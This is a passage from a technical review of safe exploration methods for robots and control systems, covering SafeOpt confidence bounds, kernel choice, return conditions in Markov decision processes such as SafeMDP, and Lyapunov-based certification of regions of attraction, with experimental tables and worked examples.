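One test of how often the bounds fail used 100 random functions with norm 10 and 10,000 noisy data sets from each. With β = 2, the true function left its confidence interval somewhere in about 27% of cases on average, though the rate varied widely between functions, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points. Such failures are unsurprising because, far from the data, the interval for a kernel with variance 1 runs only from −2 to 2, while a function with norm 10 can reach 10.

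A failed bound does harm only if the agent acts on it, so Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt itself. They again used 100 functions with norm 10 and made 10,000 runs on each, with 20 trials per run. The table compares a fixed multiplier, the computable formula at three values of B, and LoSBO, their Lipschitz-only method. Final performance is how far the agent's chosen setting gets from the threshold towards the function's best value.

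| How the agent gets its bounds | Runs not started | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β fixed at 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| Formula with B = 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| Formula with B = 10, the true norm | 30.4% | 0 | 0 | 82.5% |
| Formula with B = 20 | 68.3% | 0 | 0 | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0 | 0 | 90.9% |

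The paper doesn't define "not started", but it probably means that the agent never left its seed. On that reading, the table is the clearest measurement available of a stall caused by wide bounds. Each seed lay in the same safe stretch as the function's maximum, and all the agents used the same Lipschitz constant, calculated from the true function and raised by 10%. Even with a correct B, nearly a third of the runs were "not started", and doubling B more than doubled that share. The choice of seeds partly explains why the loss in final performance looks mild by comparison, since an agent that starts on the slope of the highest peak can score fairly well without moving.

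Setting β = 2 leads to unsafe runs less often on average than the best-known figure suggests. Fiedler and colleagues highlight 2,862 unsafe runs out of 10,000, but that is the result for the worst of the 100 functions, and the average is 4%. Someone tuning a robot that can survive an occasional fall may accept 4% in order to get started. That rate is not acceptable for a medical device, and the user can't know beforehand whether their function is an average one or the worst one. Fiedler and colleagues conclude that SafeOpt, as used in practice, is a cautious method that does not enforce hard safety constraints.

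LoSBO avoids the dilemma because its certificates do not use β, so a user can set this multiplier to 2, or change it halfway through, without affecting safety. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that this optimism is one reason LoSBO found better settings than the agent with the correct B.

LoSBO also has drawbacks. Its safety proof is deterministic, but it subtracts a noise allowance from each measurement and never averages several of them. In the experiments this allowance was twice the noise limit, because with a smaller one a safe setting near the border can produce a reading below the threshold and trigger a false alarm. A measurement can exceed the true value by at most one noise limit, so with this allowance at least one noise limit of safety margin always goes unused, however often the agent repeats the measurement. Nobody has proved that LoSBO explores everything it could. Fiedler and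 colleagues suspect that it fails to on some functions, though they found none in their tests. The experiments also supplied LoSBO with a nearly exact Lipschitz constant.

A variant called LoS-GP-UCB drops the grid and the list of expanders, and picks the certified point with the highest upper bound. It did slightly worse than LoSBO on one-dimensional functions but beat the agent that used the formula. Fiedler and colleagues also ran it on test functions with six and ten dimensions.

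### When the kernel is wrong

Even a correct formula for β gives valid bounds only with a suitable kernel. A function's norm depends on the kernel, including its lengthscale. With the Matérn kernel from the quadrotor experiments, quadrupling the lengthscale in one dimension can raise the norm up to eightfold, so a B that was valid before may be much too small. With a squared exponential kernel whose lengthscale is too long, the function may have no finite norm, and then no value of B is large enough.

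Fiedler and colleagues tested this with Matérn functions and a model whose lengthscale was four times too long. They report violations in 12.57% of all runs, and in 943 of 10,000 runs on the worst function. These figures conflict, since the worst function can't have a lower violation rate than the average, but both are far above the 1% that the formula was set to allow. A lengthscale of a fifth of the true value hurt performance more than the overlong one. LoSBO also performed worse, even though it doesn't use the kernel to certify anything, so at least part of the loss came from measuring in the wrong places. Using a squared exponential model for Matérn functions made hardly any difference when the lengthscale was right, so in these tests the lengthscale mattered more than the type of kernel.

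A long lengthscale is tempting because, by the radius formula, the first step is proportional to ℓ. An agent with a lengthscale four times as long certifies a region four times as wide from the same measurement. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, a study of tuning radio networks, compares lengthscales of 1 and 4 in simulation. The longer one suited the antenna's tilt, which affects performance smoothly, but did slightly worse for its beam width, whose effect varies a lot. The paper warns that a smoother model also raises the risk of selecting unsafe points. Neither lengthscale was best for both settings of the same antenna, which is a problem for anyone who has to choose one before the first trial.

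### Narrower bounds from other data and other assumptions

An overestimate of B stalls the agent and an underestimate endangers it, but data give only a lower limit on B, as they do for the Lipschitz constant. The smallest norm of any function that passes through a set of noise-free measurements y is √(yᵀK⁻¹y), so the true function's norm is at least that. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known ways of expressing the norm and found none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into a number.

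Some methods nevertheless estimate an upper bound on the norm. According to *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, these methods are either heuristic or have guarantees that hold on average over a distribution of functions. An average guarantee is useful if the constraint is typical of the distribution, but it does not protect an unusual machine, for which the estimate may be too low. The row for B = 2.5 in the table above shows what can happen in that case.

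Data from similar systems can also narrow the bounds. The radio-network study attributes confinement to a poorly chosen seed combined with a conservative exploration parameter. An agent with both may never leave its first region, and it then settles for the best setting there. The study takes this diagnosis from earlier work and does not measure how often confinement happens. Its own exploration parameter, β, is 2, and the square root of β puts the confidence bounds about 1.4 standard deviations from the mean. According to the study, a lower value would leave the search stuck in local optima. But β also sets the lower confidence bound, so raising it shrinks the region the agent may search.

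The study's remedy is to borrow measurements from another antenna. Before tuning the tilt of a new antenna, the program compares how the antennas respond to changes in beam width. It then copies ten tilt results into the model from the antenna whose response correlates best with the new one's. The correlation coefficient enters the kernel as an extra input, so the borrowed results count for less than the antenna's own. Across 15 simulated networks with ten seeds each, the agent reached the best tilt about seven trials earlier than SafeOpt-MC. In a live network, where one trial can take a day, that would save about a week. The gain was smaller for beam width, where the two methods' results overlapped considerably. When the program borrowed from the least similar antenna instead, the agent did about as well as it did without borrowed results.

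This is good evidence that borrowed data can speed up the early phase. The evidence on safety is weaker, because the comparison measured the best performance found, not the number of violations. Some of the certificates now depend on the assumption that two antennas with similar responses to beam width also respond similarly to tilt. Meta-learning borrows more by learning the whole prior, including the kernel and its lengthscale, from earlier tasks. It can replace a guessed lengthscale with one that has worked before, but it assumes that the new task resembles the old ones, including in how steeply the constraint falls near its edge.

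*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* uses neither B nor β. The user describes the constraint as a sum of chosen basis functions with random coefficients. The program draws many functions from this description and adjusts each one to match the measurements up to simulated noise. The bounds at each setting are the lowest and highest values among the adjusted functions.

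A theorem from scenario optimization, a method for making decisions from random samples, gives the number of draws. For a grid of 100 settings with one performance function and one constraint, about 4,500 draws give 99% confidence that the bounds fail with probability at most 10%. If the values at a setting are roughly Gaussian, the lowest of 4,500 draws lies about 3.5 standard deviations below the mean. The bounds are therefore wider than with β = 2, but they cover the entire grid at once. The paper also derives a version that can be tighter.

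The main advantage is that the basis functions may contain jumps. An engineer who knows that performance collapses when a vehicle crashes can include that collapse in the basis functions, which is awkward with an ordinary kernel. But the guarantee holds only if the real constraint comes from the same distribution as the draws. It also applies to each round separately, so the risk can add up over a long run. In a test on a real Furuta pendulum, which balances on a rotating arm, the agent enlarged its safe set over 20 trials and found much better control parameters without a violation.

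### Letting violations set the multiplier

An agent that can survive a few violations can use them to calibrate β. This is the idea of Safe-BOCP, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024 and which Avery, Castro da Silva and Jensen (2026), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, build on. The user chooses the share α of trials that may violate the constraint. After each trial the program updates a running score Δ,

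Δₜ₊₁ = Δₜ + η (errₜ − a)

where errₜ is 1 after a violation and 0 otherwise, η is a step size, and a is a target rate that depends on α, η and the planned number of trials. It then sets

β = Φ⁻¹((1 + Δ)/2)

with Δ clipped to the range from 0 to 1 and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. A score of 0.95 gives β = 1.96. As the score approaches 1, β grows without limit and the agent has to retreat to its seed.

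Suppose the user allows violations in 10% of 100 trials, sets η to 1 and starts with a score of 0.95. The target rate a is then about 0.09. β falls to 0.67 after five safe trials and to zero after eleven, so the agent then uses the posterior mean with no margin. One violation at that point raises β back to about 1.5.

An agent of this kind is unlikely to stay stuck because of wide bounds, since every trial at the seed without a violation makes the next certificate easier to obtain. The limit on violations also holds without any assumption about the norm or the kernel. But the method relies on tolerating some violations. The formula for a gives a positive number only if the number of violations allowed over the whole run exceeds one, so the method is unsuitable where a single crash ends the experiment. The program must also be able to detect after each trial whether a violation occurred.

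That last requirement fails when safety means doing no worse than an established alternative. In a trial of a new drug for high blood pressure, a doctor can measure how a patient responds to the new drug but not how the same patient would have responded to the standard one. Avery and colleagues estimate the missing outcome from earlier patients. They fit a predictor to one part of the old data and check on another part how far the predictions fall short. From these errors they calculate an upper limit U that the standard drug's effect stays below with probability 1 − ε (here ε is a probability of failure, not the tolerance from earlier). The new drug, with measured effect Y, passes if

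Y − U + ω ≥ 0

where ω is the loss that the doctor would accept. Since U can fail too, the program works with a slightly lower violation rate than the user's α.

This adds a second margin of caution on top of β. The less predictable the standard treatment is, the higher U is and the fewer new treatments the agent can certify, even if they are just as good. The agent always has a safe option, because the standard treatment counts as safe by definition. If the patients change gradually, Avery and colleagues have the agent give the standard treatment at every other step to keep the data up to date, which leaves only half of the trials for exploration.

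## How the need to return shrinks the region

Between flights, an engineer can give the quadrotor any pair of gains, however far it is from the last pair. A rover, by contrast, can measure a patch of ground only by driving there over other ground, and afterwards it has to drive on. A patch that is safe to stand on may therefore still be a bad place to go, because the rover may not be able to leave it safely.

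One reviewer of the SafeMDP paper by Turchetta and colleagues asked why an agent that is always in a safe state needs to be able to return to other safe states. It needs to because a safe state may have no safe exit. For example, any move out could damage a rover at the bottom of a steep crater. The rover can stay where it is and lose only the rest of its mission. An aeroplane with no safe move can't stop in mid-air, so it would have to make a dangerous one.

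### Getting home with a given probability

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines safety as the ability to return. A Markov decision process models an agent that moves between states by choosing actions, whose results may be random. The process is ergodic if the agent can get from any state to any other, so that it can eventually undo every mistake. Most exploration algorithms have guarantees that assume ergodicity, but physical systems are rarely ergodic because some mistakes, such as crashing a helicopter, cannot be undone.

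Moldovan and Abbeel therefore set a weaker requirement. Suppose the agent leaves its home state under some exploration policy and an operator recalls it at a random time. The exploration policy is δ-safe if some return policy would then bring the agent home with probability at least δ. (Here δ is a probability of success, whereas in the earlier sections it was a probability of failure.) The same return policy has to be used in every version of the world that the agent considers possible. If the way home leads through one of two passages and the agent doesn't know which, going out is unsafe, even though a way home certainly exists.

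Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method that works in general. Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. Their program plans in a single averaged world and subtracts a penalty for each move whose outcome is uncertain. It first computes the best return policy, then the best exploration policy that keeps the probability of return above δ.

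The penalty makes the agent more cautious than necessary. In one test grid, each square has a height from 1 to 5, and the agent can drop any distance but climb only one level. A move east leaves a way back for four of the five possible heights of an unseen square, so it is safe with probability 0.8. The program overestimates the risk by a factor of two and makes the move only if δ is 0.6 or lower. In another grid the agent at first rejects a move to the south-east because it knows of no way back, then accepts it after seeing more of the map.

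They also simulated a rover on a 2 by 1 kilometre area of Mars, divided into 20-metre squares. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5. They measured exploration by how much the entropy (uncertainty) of the height model fell in 15,000 steps. With no safety requirement, entropy fell by 3,214, because the rover soon got stuck in a crater. It fell by 7,680 at δ = 0.98, 12,660 at 0.90 and 35,975 at 0.70.

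A return requirement can increase exploration as well as limit it. Even the strictest requirement more than doubled what the rover learned, but tightening it from 0.70 to 0.98 removed almost four-fifths of the gain. These figures come from one area, so the ratios are only a rough guide.

### SafeMDP's three conditions

SafeMDP deals with an easier case. Every action has one certain result, which the agent knows in advance, and only the safety value r(s) of each state is unknown. Turchetta and colleagues can then treat safety and movement separately, with one operator for each condition that a new state must meet. For a set S that the agent may already visit, the operators are

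R_safe(S) = S ∪ { s : r(s′) − ε − L·d(s, s′) > h for some s′ in S }

R_reach(S) = S ∪ { s : some action leads from a state in S to s }

R_ret(P, S) = S ∪ { s in P : some action leads from s into S }

R_safe is essentially the expansion operator from SafeOpt. R_reach adds the states that are one move away. R_ret adds the states in P from which one move leads back into S, where P contains the states that pass the safety test. Applying R_ret repeatedly gives R̄_ret, which allows return routes of any length as long as they stay inside P. A state has to pass all three tests, so the full operator is their intersection:

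R_ε(S) = R_safe(S) ∩ R_reach(S) ∩ R̄_ret(R_safe(S), S)

The completeness theorem covers only the set that this operator produces from the seed, so it does not require the agent to explore safe states that have no certified way back.

The program uses confidence bounds in place of the true values and keeps two sets. The first contains every state that passes the safety test. The second contains only those that the rover can also reach and leave again, and the rover takes measurements only there. In each round, the program picks the most uncertain expander in the second set and uses Dijkstra's algorithm to find the shortest certified route to it. The rover drives there and takes a measurement, and the program then updates both sets.

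The seed must also meet the movement conditions. The rover must be able to get from any seed state to any other without leaving the seed, although a single state is enough if the rover can stay there. Given such a seed, Turchetta and colleagues prove that a certified route always exists between any two states the rover may visit.

### A safe square with an uncertified exit

The return condition can exclude safe ground, as in a grid of four squares with A and B on top, C below A, and D below B. The rover can drive both ways between A and B and between B and D. It can also drop from A to C, but it can't climb back up, so its only way out of C is through D.

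The seed consists of A and B, the threshold is 0, L is 1, and neighbouring squares are a distance of 1 apart. The safety value of A lies between 1.5 and 1.7, and that of B between 0.6 and 1.6. A certifies everything within a distance of 1.5, which includes C but not D. B certifies only what lies within 0.6, which includes no other square. C therefore passes the safety test, and the rover could reach it in one move. But the exit from C leads through D, which is uncertified, so the rover has to stay out of C.

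Only a measurement at B, the only expander, could bring C into the region. If the lower bound at B rises to 1.0, B certifies D. The rover can then drop into C and return through D, so both squares join the region in the same round. More measurements at A would not help, because D is at a distance of 2 from A and even the upper bound at A is only 1.7.

If the true value at B is 0.8, its lower bound can never correctly reach 1.0, so C and D remain closed even if both are safe. A high enough value at C would also certify D, since the two squares are neighbours. But the rover is not allowed to measure C until it has certified D, and here it has no other way to certify D. In general, the agent has to certify a one-way loop from outside, including every state on the route back, before it enters.

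The algorithm counts a state as an expander if a measurement there could make any new state pass the safety test, whether or not the rover could reach that new state or use it as a way out. On a large map, the rover may therefore take many measurements elsewhere before the one that opens a return route.

### Rover exploration on Mars terrain

The 120-by-70-metre Mars map described earlier had a hill in one corner that the simulated rover couldn't climb and a crater in another that it couldn't leave. The rover started on a fairly flat stretch. Because the danger lies in the move rather than the square, Turchetta and colleagues added an artificial state for each move, which let them run the algorithm unchanged.

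The safety value of a move is the height of the square the rover leaves minus the height of the square it enters. Driving downhill therefore scores higher than driving on level ground, and the steeper the crater wall, the higher the score for driving into the crater, so only the return condition can keep the rover out.

The rover can climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, or 0.58 metres per one-metre square, but Turchetta and colleagues set the threshold at 25 degrees, or 0.47 metres. The tolerance ε was 0.15 metres, so under the theorem's definition the agent would have to certify new moves only if they climb less than about 0.32 metres, a slope of 17.5 degrees. It may certify steeper moves if its estimates are precise enough.

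They ran SafeMDP and four simpler strategies for 525 iterations each, or until the first attempt at an unsafe move.

| Strategy | Result |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | No unsafe move; explored over 80% of the safely reachable area |
| SafeMDP without expanders | No unsafe move; explored only a small part of that area |
| Safety test but no return condition | Quickly reached a state with no safe path to its next target |
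| No safety limit | Drove across the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move |
| Random moves | Attempted an unsafe move after some exploration |

The strategy without expanders measured whichever certified move was most uncertain, so the comparison suggests expanders matter a lot for speed. The strategy without a safety limit checked that it could return, but it used a model in which Mars is flat. Every square in that model is reachable from every other, so the check ruled nothing out.

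The experiment also depended on a well-chosen model. Turchetta and colleagues tuned theirs to a lengthscale of 14.5 metres and a prior standard deviation of 10 metres for the heights. With their Matérn kernel, the height difference between neighbouring squares has a prior standard deviation of about 0.89 metres, almost twice the permitted climb. The rover therefore can't certify a step until it has measurements from nearby.

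Another reviewer of Turchetta and colleagues' paper asked how to choose these values for unknown terrain and how sensitive the rover's safety is to them. The experiment doesn't show either, so 80% is best read as the result for a model that suits the map. Two reviewers also wanted a comparison with Moldovan and Abbeel's method, which had been tested on terrain at the same coordinates.

### When the agent may not land where it aimed

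The return condition is harder to define when moves have random outcomes. Moldovan and Abbeel argue that a list of safe states and actions is then not enough. If a move carries a 10% risk of a fatal fall, an agent that makes it once survives with probability 0.9, but one that repeats it indefinitely will almost surely fall. Whether the move is acceptable therefore depends on how often the agent makes it.

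*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (the paper and the method share the name) can still work with sets of states, because it forbids every move that has any chance of leaving certified ground. Repeating a permitted move then adds no risk. The agent has to know the probability of each outcome in advance, and it computes its region as follows:

1. It takes the states that pass the safety test and looks for those with a suitable action. The action must have some chance of leading into the old safe set and no chance of leading to an uncertified state. It repeats this search with the states it has found added to the target, until no more qualify.
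2. A random slip could still carry the agent to a certified state that did not qualify. The agent therefore repeats the whole search and allows only the qualifying states as ground, until no more drop out. From each remaining state it can get back with probability 1, although this may take arbitrarily long.
3. It may aim for a new state only if every possible landing point of the move is among the remaining states.

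In the grid experiments, a robot that tried to move up reached the square directly above it with probability 0.35. Otherwise it landed on one of the two squares diagonally above it, each with probability 0.325. The other directions worked the same way. SafeMDP's rover could drive straight through a safe corridor one square wide, but this robot can't use one, because every move along it could end in a wall.

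The simulations compared the method with an adapted version of GoOSE, a goal-directed successor to SafeMDP that searches similar maps faster. GoOSE assumes moves are deterministic. In the adapted version, the robot checks its intended next state and replans if that state looks unsafe. The last column of the table below gives the share of runs that ended with neither success nor a violation. In most of these runs, the robot had probably run out of certified places to go.

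| Task | Method | Reached the goal | Violated the limit | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 80 trials | Adapted GoOSE | 35% | 65% | 0 |
| Grid, 80 trials | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Continuous space, 425 runs | Adapted GoOSE | 41.8% | 49.8% | 8.4% |
| Continuous space, 425 runs | Adapted GoOSE, falling β | 48.2% | 51.3% | 0.5% |
| Continuous space, 425 runs | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 70.4% | 6.8% | 22.8% |
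| Continuous space, 425 runs | Safe Stochastic Explorer, falling β | 88.5% | 9.9% | 1.7% |

On the grid, where about two-thirds of all moves went astray, the method reached the goal every time without a violation. This is strong evidence that an agent should account for random moves when they are this common, but GoOSE was not designed for such conditions.

The continuous version gives up the guarantee of return because tracking exact sets of states would take too much computation. It checks only that the likely landing area of each move is safe. The paper attributes the remaining violations mainly to poorly chosen Gaussian process parameters.

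"Falling β" means that the program multiplies β, the confidence multiplier, by 0.99 each time it finds no target, down to a minimum of 1.45. This cut unresolved runs from 22.8% to 1.7% but raised violations from 6.8% to 9.9%. In another study with more random moves, the version with a fixed β became too conservative and its performance fell.

The same trade-off appeared when a simulated robot arm had to push past objects of unknown weight without tipping any too far. All methods used a falling β in these 55 trials. The adapted GoOSE succeeded in 36% and violated the limit in 51%. With an assumed variance of 0.000175 for the arm's moves, the new method succeeded in 82% and violated the limit in 4%. Raising the assumed variance to 0.0002 eliminated the violations but lowered the success rate to 76%. The region can also shrink when there are several objects, because an object that moves may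 block a route the arm needed. A real arm later completed two such tasks with weighted crisp cans, without a violation.

### What known, deterministic moves make possible

Each move in SafeMDP has only one result, so the rover needs less certified ground than an agent whose moves have random results. To enter a state, the rover needs one certified route in and one certified route out. The other agent also needs every state it could slip into along those routes to be certified. The SafeMDP rover can also follow a whole route without checking for slips and replanning.

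Deterministic moves also make the return test a simple search through the certified states. Moldovan and Abbeel's program has to solve a new planning problem after every step. On their Mars grid of 5,000 squares, this took about 5.9 seconds per step at δ = 0.98, compared with 1.6 seconds without a safety requirement. At that rate, 15,000 steps take about a day. Turchetta and colleagues say that their method needs less computation, but they report no timings.

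The assumption is less restrictive than it sounds, because an engineer can move some of the uncertainty into the safety function. In the Mars map model, every move succeeds, and the unknown heights determine whether the move is safe. This doesn't work for wheel slip on sand, where the same command can take the rover to different places.

The outcomes of an agent's moves may also be deterministic but unknown. Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues handle this case in *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*. They assume Lipschitz continuity and guarantee that the agent visits no unsafe state while it learns where its actions lead. SafeMDP's guarantee allows a small probability of failure, but theirs does not. They tested the method on simulated navigation tasks.

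## How Lyapunov certificates limit growth

SafeMDP shows that a rover can return by finding a certified route back, one known move at a time. This does not work for a machine in continuous motion whose dynamics (the rule that determines its next state) are partly unknown. For this case, control engineers use an older method. They look for a Lyapunov function v, which assigns a number to every state, is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and falls at every step. Energy is the standard example, because a swinging pendulum with friction loses energy until it hangs at rest.

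A level set of v contains all states with v(x) ≤ c, for some number c. If each step from a state in the set lowers v, except at the target, the system stays in the set and eventually reaches the target. The whole level set therefore belongs to the region of attraction, the states from which a given controller brings the system back to its target. The engineer has to check only one step from each state instead of following every trajectory to its end.

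### Learning the region from measurements

Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues (2016), in *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems*, use this idea for safe exploration. They start with an imperfect model of the system, a fixed controller designed for that model, a Lyapunov function v, and a small level set of v as the seed. A Gaussian process estimates the model's error. Because v has to fall, the cautious choice is an upper confidence bound on its rate of change, which the program calculates at each point of a grid. The program certifies the largest level set in which all these bounds are sufficiently negative. It then drives the system to the most uncertain state in that set, takes a measurement and repeats the calculation.

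In the 2017 paper that supplied the newer formula for β, Berkenkamp and colleagues also let the agent improve its policy. Time now advances in steps. If the system is in state x and takes action u, the Gaussian process predicts the next state as μ(x, u) with standard deviation σ(x, u). With high probability, the next Lyapunov value is at most

w(x, u) = v(μ(x, u)) + L_v β σ(x, u)

where L_v is the Lipschitz constant of v. A grid point x passes the test under policy π if

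w(x, π(x)) < v(x) − L_Δv τ

Here τ is the greatest distance from any state to the nearest grid point, and L_Δv limits how fast the one-step change in v can vary with distance. The extra term L_Δv τ covers the states between grid points. The program searches for the policy that gives the largest passing level set, takes a measurement at the most uncertain state-action pair it can safely try, and updates the model.

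The paper proves a completeness theorem like SafeOpt's for an idealized version of this algorithm. But the reachable set here depends on the chosen Lyapunov function, the grid and the permitted policies. A poor choice of any of these can leave most of the safe region uncertified even after the agent finishes exploring.

### One failing state limits every direction

SafeOpt can certify settings on both sides of one that fails, but a level set must stop below a failing state's value of v because it includes every state with a lower value. Suppose v is the squared distance from the target in two dimensions, and the true region of attraction is a disc of radius 1. If one grid point at distance 0.3 fails, the certified disc has a radius of less than 0.3 and covers less than 9% of the safe area. The agent can't use the states beyond that radius on the opposite side, even if they all pass.

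If a point fails certification because its dynamics are uncertain, the agent has to learn about it from nearby measurements, because it can't visit points outside the certified set. If the point fails because v rises there under the current policy, more data won't help, but a different action might. The 2017 algorithm can change its policy, so it can remove some obstacles that would permanently stop the fixed-policy version. Its choice of actions is still restricted, because the policy must also obey a Lipschitz limit.

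A state can be safe even if the Lyapunov function v rises from there. For example, a pendulum swinging away from its target keeps getting farther away at first, even if the controller is strong enough to bring it back. If v depends only on distance from the target, it rises during this time, so it can't certify the state even though the state is in the region of attraction.

Even if v falls everywhere in the safe region, its level sets may not match the region's shape. The level sets of a quadratic function are ellipsoids, and the largest ellipsoid that fits inside a box covers 79% of it in two dimensions, 31% in four and 8% in six. Real regions of attraction are rarely boxes, but the example shows how quickly coverage can shrink as the number of dimensions grows.

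The function also limits the certificate to a region around one target. Berkenkamp and colleagues assume that v has no flat spots away from the target, which makes every level set a single connected region. The system doesn't move at any other resting point, so v doesn't fall there, and any level set that contains this point fails the test. The certificate therefore can't include a safe region around a second resting point (the next section covers separate regions in general).

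### Exploratory actions must land inside

To learn how the system responds to other actions, the agent has to depart from its policy for a step. It may try action u in a certified state x only if

w(x, u) ≤ c

so that even the worst plausible next state lies in the certified level set. From there, the current policy serves as a backup policy and brings the system back.

This rule restricts the agent most when it is near the boundary. Suppose the action is added to the state, so that the next state is x + u, and let v(x) = x² on the interval from −1 to 1, which makes L_v equal to 2. Suppose also that the certified set reaches from −0.5 to 0.5, so c is 0.25, and that βσ is 0.03. The rule requires (x + u)² + 0.06 ≤ 0.25, so the agent must aim for a point within about 0.44 of the target. At x = 0 it may try any action between about −0.44 and 0.44. At x = 0.45 it may not try to stay where it is.

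Berkenkamp and colleagues note that actions far from the current policy are unlikely to enlarge the region, so in practice they let the agent try only actions close to the policy's own. The proof assumes that the agent can reach any state in the certified set to measure it, but many real machines can't. If clearing a failing state requires measurements from a part of the set the agent can't reach, the set stops growing there.

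### The margin for gaps in the grid

More data can shrink σ, but it doesn't change the margin L_Δv τ. Berkenkamp and colleagues calculate the constant as

L_Δv = L_v L_f (L_π + 1) + L_v

where L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics and the policy. For the system above with the policy u = −0.1x, we have L_v = 2, L_f = 1 and L_π = 0.1, so L_Δv is 4.2. Each step takes the state from x to 0.9x and lowers v from x² to 0.81x², a decrease of 0.19x². Even an agent that knows the dynamics perfectly can pass a grid point only if

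0.19x² > 4.2τ

At τ = 0.001, this excludes every state within about 0.15 of the target. At τ = 0.01, it excludes every state within 0.47, and at τ = 0.05, no state in the interval passes. Yet v falls at every state except the target, and the policy is safe on the whole interval.

| τ | Grid points | Failing zone, u = −0.1x | Same policy, local constants | Failing zone, u = −0.5x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
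| 0.001 | 1,000 | up to 0.15 | up to 0.02 | up to 0.08 |
| 0.01 | 100 | up to 0.47 | up to 0.23 | up to 0.26 |
| 0.05 | 20 | all states | all states | up to 0.58 |

The formula's value of 4.2 is very conservative in this example. The true decrease, 0.19x², has a slope of at most 0.38, about an eleventh of that. The formula gives a higher value because it adds the largest possible change in v at the current state to the largest possible change at the next state, but the two states move together, so most of the change cancels. With a slope of 0.38, the failing zone at τ = 0.01 would end at 0.14.

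The fourth column replaces the global L_v with the steepest slope of v near each state, which is small close to the target. A stronger controller also helps, as the last column shows. It raises L_Δv to 5, but v also falls faster, by 0.75x² per step. A weaker controller, u = −0.01x, extends the failing zone at τ = 0.001 to 0.45. A short time step has the same effect, because the state moves less and v falls less per step, while the margin hardly changes.

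The grid point nearest the target always fails the decrease test, however fine the grid is. The change in v is zero at the target, so within a distance τ of it v can decrease by at most L_Δv τ, and the test requires a larger decrease. Both papers therefore exempt the seed. The 2016 algorithm always adds the seed to the level set it has found, and the version with a proof of full exploration treats v as decreasing at the seed states from the start. The 2017 version sets the initial confidence intervals as if the seed had already passed the stricter test. According to the paper, this allows for initial policies that are safe but do not meet that test.

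The exemption helps only if the seed covers the whole failing zone. Suppose the seed in our example extends from −0.2 to 0.2. At τ = 0.001, every grid point outside it passes once the agent knows the dynamics well enough, so the certified set can grow to the whole interval. At τ = 0.01, the points between 0.2 and 0.47 fail, so the agent stays in its seed permanently, even though every point beyond 0.47 would pass.

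A larger seed is not always available, because engineers usually get it from a model that is accurate only near the target. The method in *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026), for example, needs only a linear approximation of the system that some controller can stabilize, and it learns the remaining dynamics online with a Gaussian process.

A finer grid shrinks the failing zone, but the number of points grows even faster with dimension here than it does for SafeOpt. Berkenkamp and colleagues measure distance by adding up the differences in all coordinates, so the spacing must shrink as dimensions are added. A regular grid on the range from −1 to 1 in each of q dimensions needs about (q/τ)^q points. At τ = 0.01, that is 100 points in one dimension, 40,000 in two, 27 million in three and about 26 billion in four. A quadrotor's motion takes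 about twelve numbers to describe, so its grid would need some 10³⁷ points. SafeOpt could tune the quadrotor's two controller gains because it searched over possible gains rather than possible motions.

### Two pendulum simulations

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the fixed-policy method in 2016 on a simulated pendulum that had to balance upright. Its motor was too weak to recover from a tilt of more than 30 degrees. The controller came from a linear model that ignored friction and assumed a mass of 0.10 kg instead of 0.15 kg. That model overestimated the safe region, so an engineer who trusted it would have operated the pendulum in unsafe states.

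The agent started with a seed of 5 degrees of tilt and 10 degrees per second of speed, a confidence multiplier of 2 and τ = 0.002. After 100 measurements, the certified region lay inside the true one but was noticeably smaller. The paper attributes the difference to the grid margin and notes that a smaller τ would enlarge the certified region. The true region was the largest safe level set of the same quadratic function, so the function's shape can't explain the difference.

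In the 2017 pendulum simulation, the agent also trained a neural network as its policy. It again started from a model with too low a mass and no friction, and the resulting policy was safe only in a small region. After 50 data points, the certified region had grown considerably and still lay inside the true region of attraction. The pendulum never fell during learning, and the final policy controlled it much better than the first. The paper plots the regions but doesn't give the percentage certified.

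This success depended on two shortcuts. The first was the fixed β of 2 described earlier. Its guarantee holds only for each state individually, which is a serious limitation because a level set is a valid region of attraction only if v falls at all its states. The second was the use of local Lipschitz constants for v, as in the fourth column of the table. This does not weaken the guarantee, and the paper says it "greatly speeds up exploration".

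The practical algorithm also differs from the one in the proof. Finding the policy with the largest certified region is intractable, so the program adjusts the neural network by gradient descent and then checks how large a level set it can certify. If the region has shrunk, the agent can go back to the previous policy. Berkenkamp and colleagues state that they keep the safety guarantees but "sacrifice exploration guarantees". The simulation shows that the certified region can grow in a two-dimensional system, but the practical algorithm is not guaranteed to reach the limit in the theorem.

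### Fitting the function to the region

If the level sets have the wrong shape, the agent can try a different Lyapunov function. Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018), in *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, let a neural network φ learn one of the form

v(x) = φ(x)ᵀ φ(x)

The function v is never negative. Restricting the network's weights and activation functions ensures that φ is zero only at the target, so v is positive everywhere else. Training therefore only has to make v fall in as large a region as possible.

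The program first certifies the largest level set it can with the current network. It then samples states from a slightly larger level set and simulates each for a number of steps. If a state ends up in the certified set, it belongs to the region of attraction, since the controller will bring it from there to the equilibrium. The program labels such states as safe and the others as unsafe, and trains the network to include the safe ones in the next level set. A second term in the training objective penalizes increases in v at safe states. The program then checks the new function on a grid, so a badly trained network can shrink the certified region but can't cause an unsafe state to be certified.

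On a simulated pendulum with limited torque, the network certified almost all of the true region after 18 rounds of training. It certified more than either a quadratic function or a sixth-degree polynomial computed with sum-of-squares programming, an established method. The polynomial did poorly partly because this method couldn't represent the torque limit, so the comparison does not show that polynomials are generally worse.

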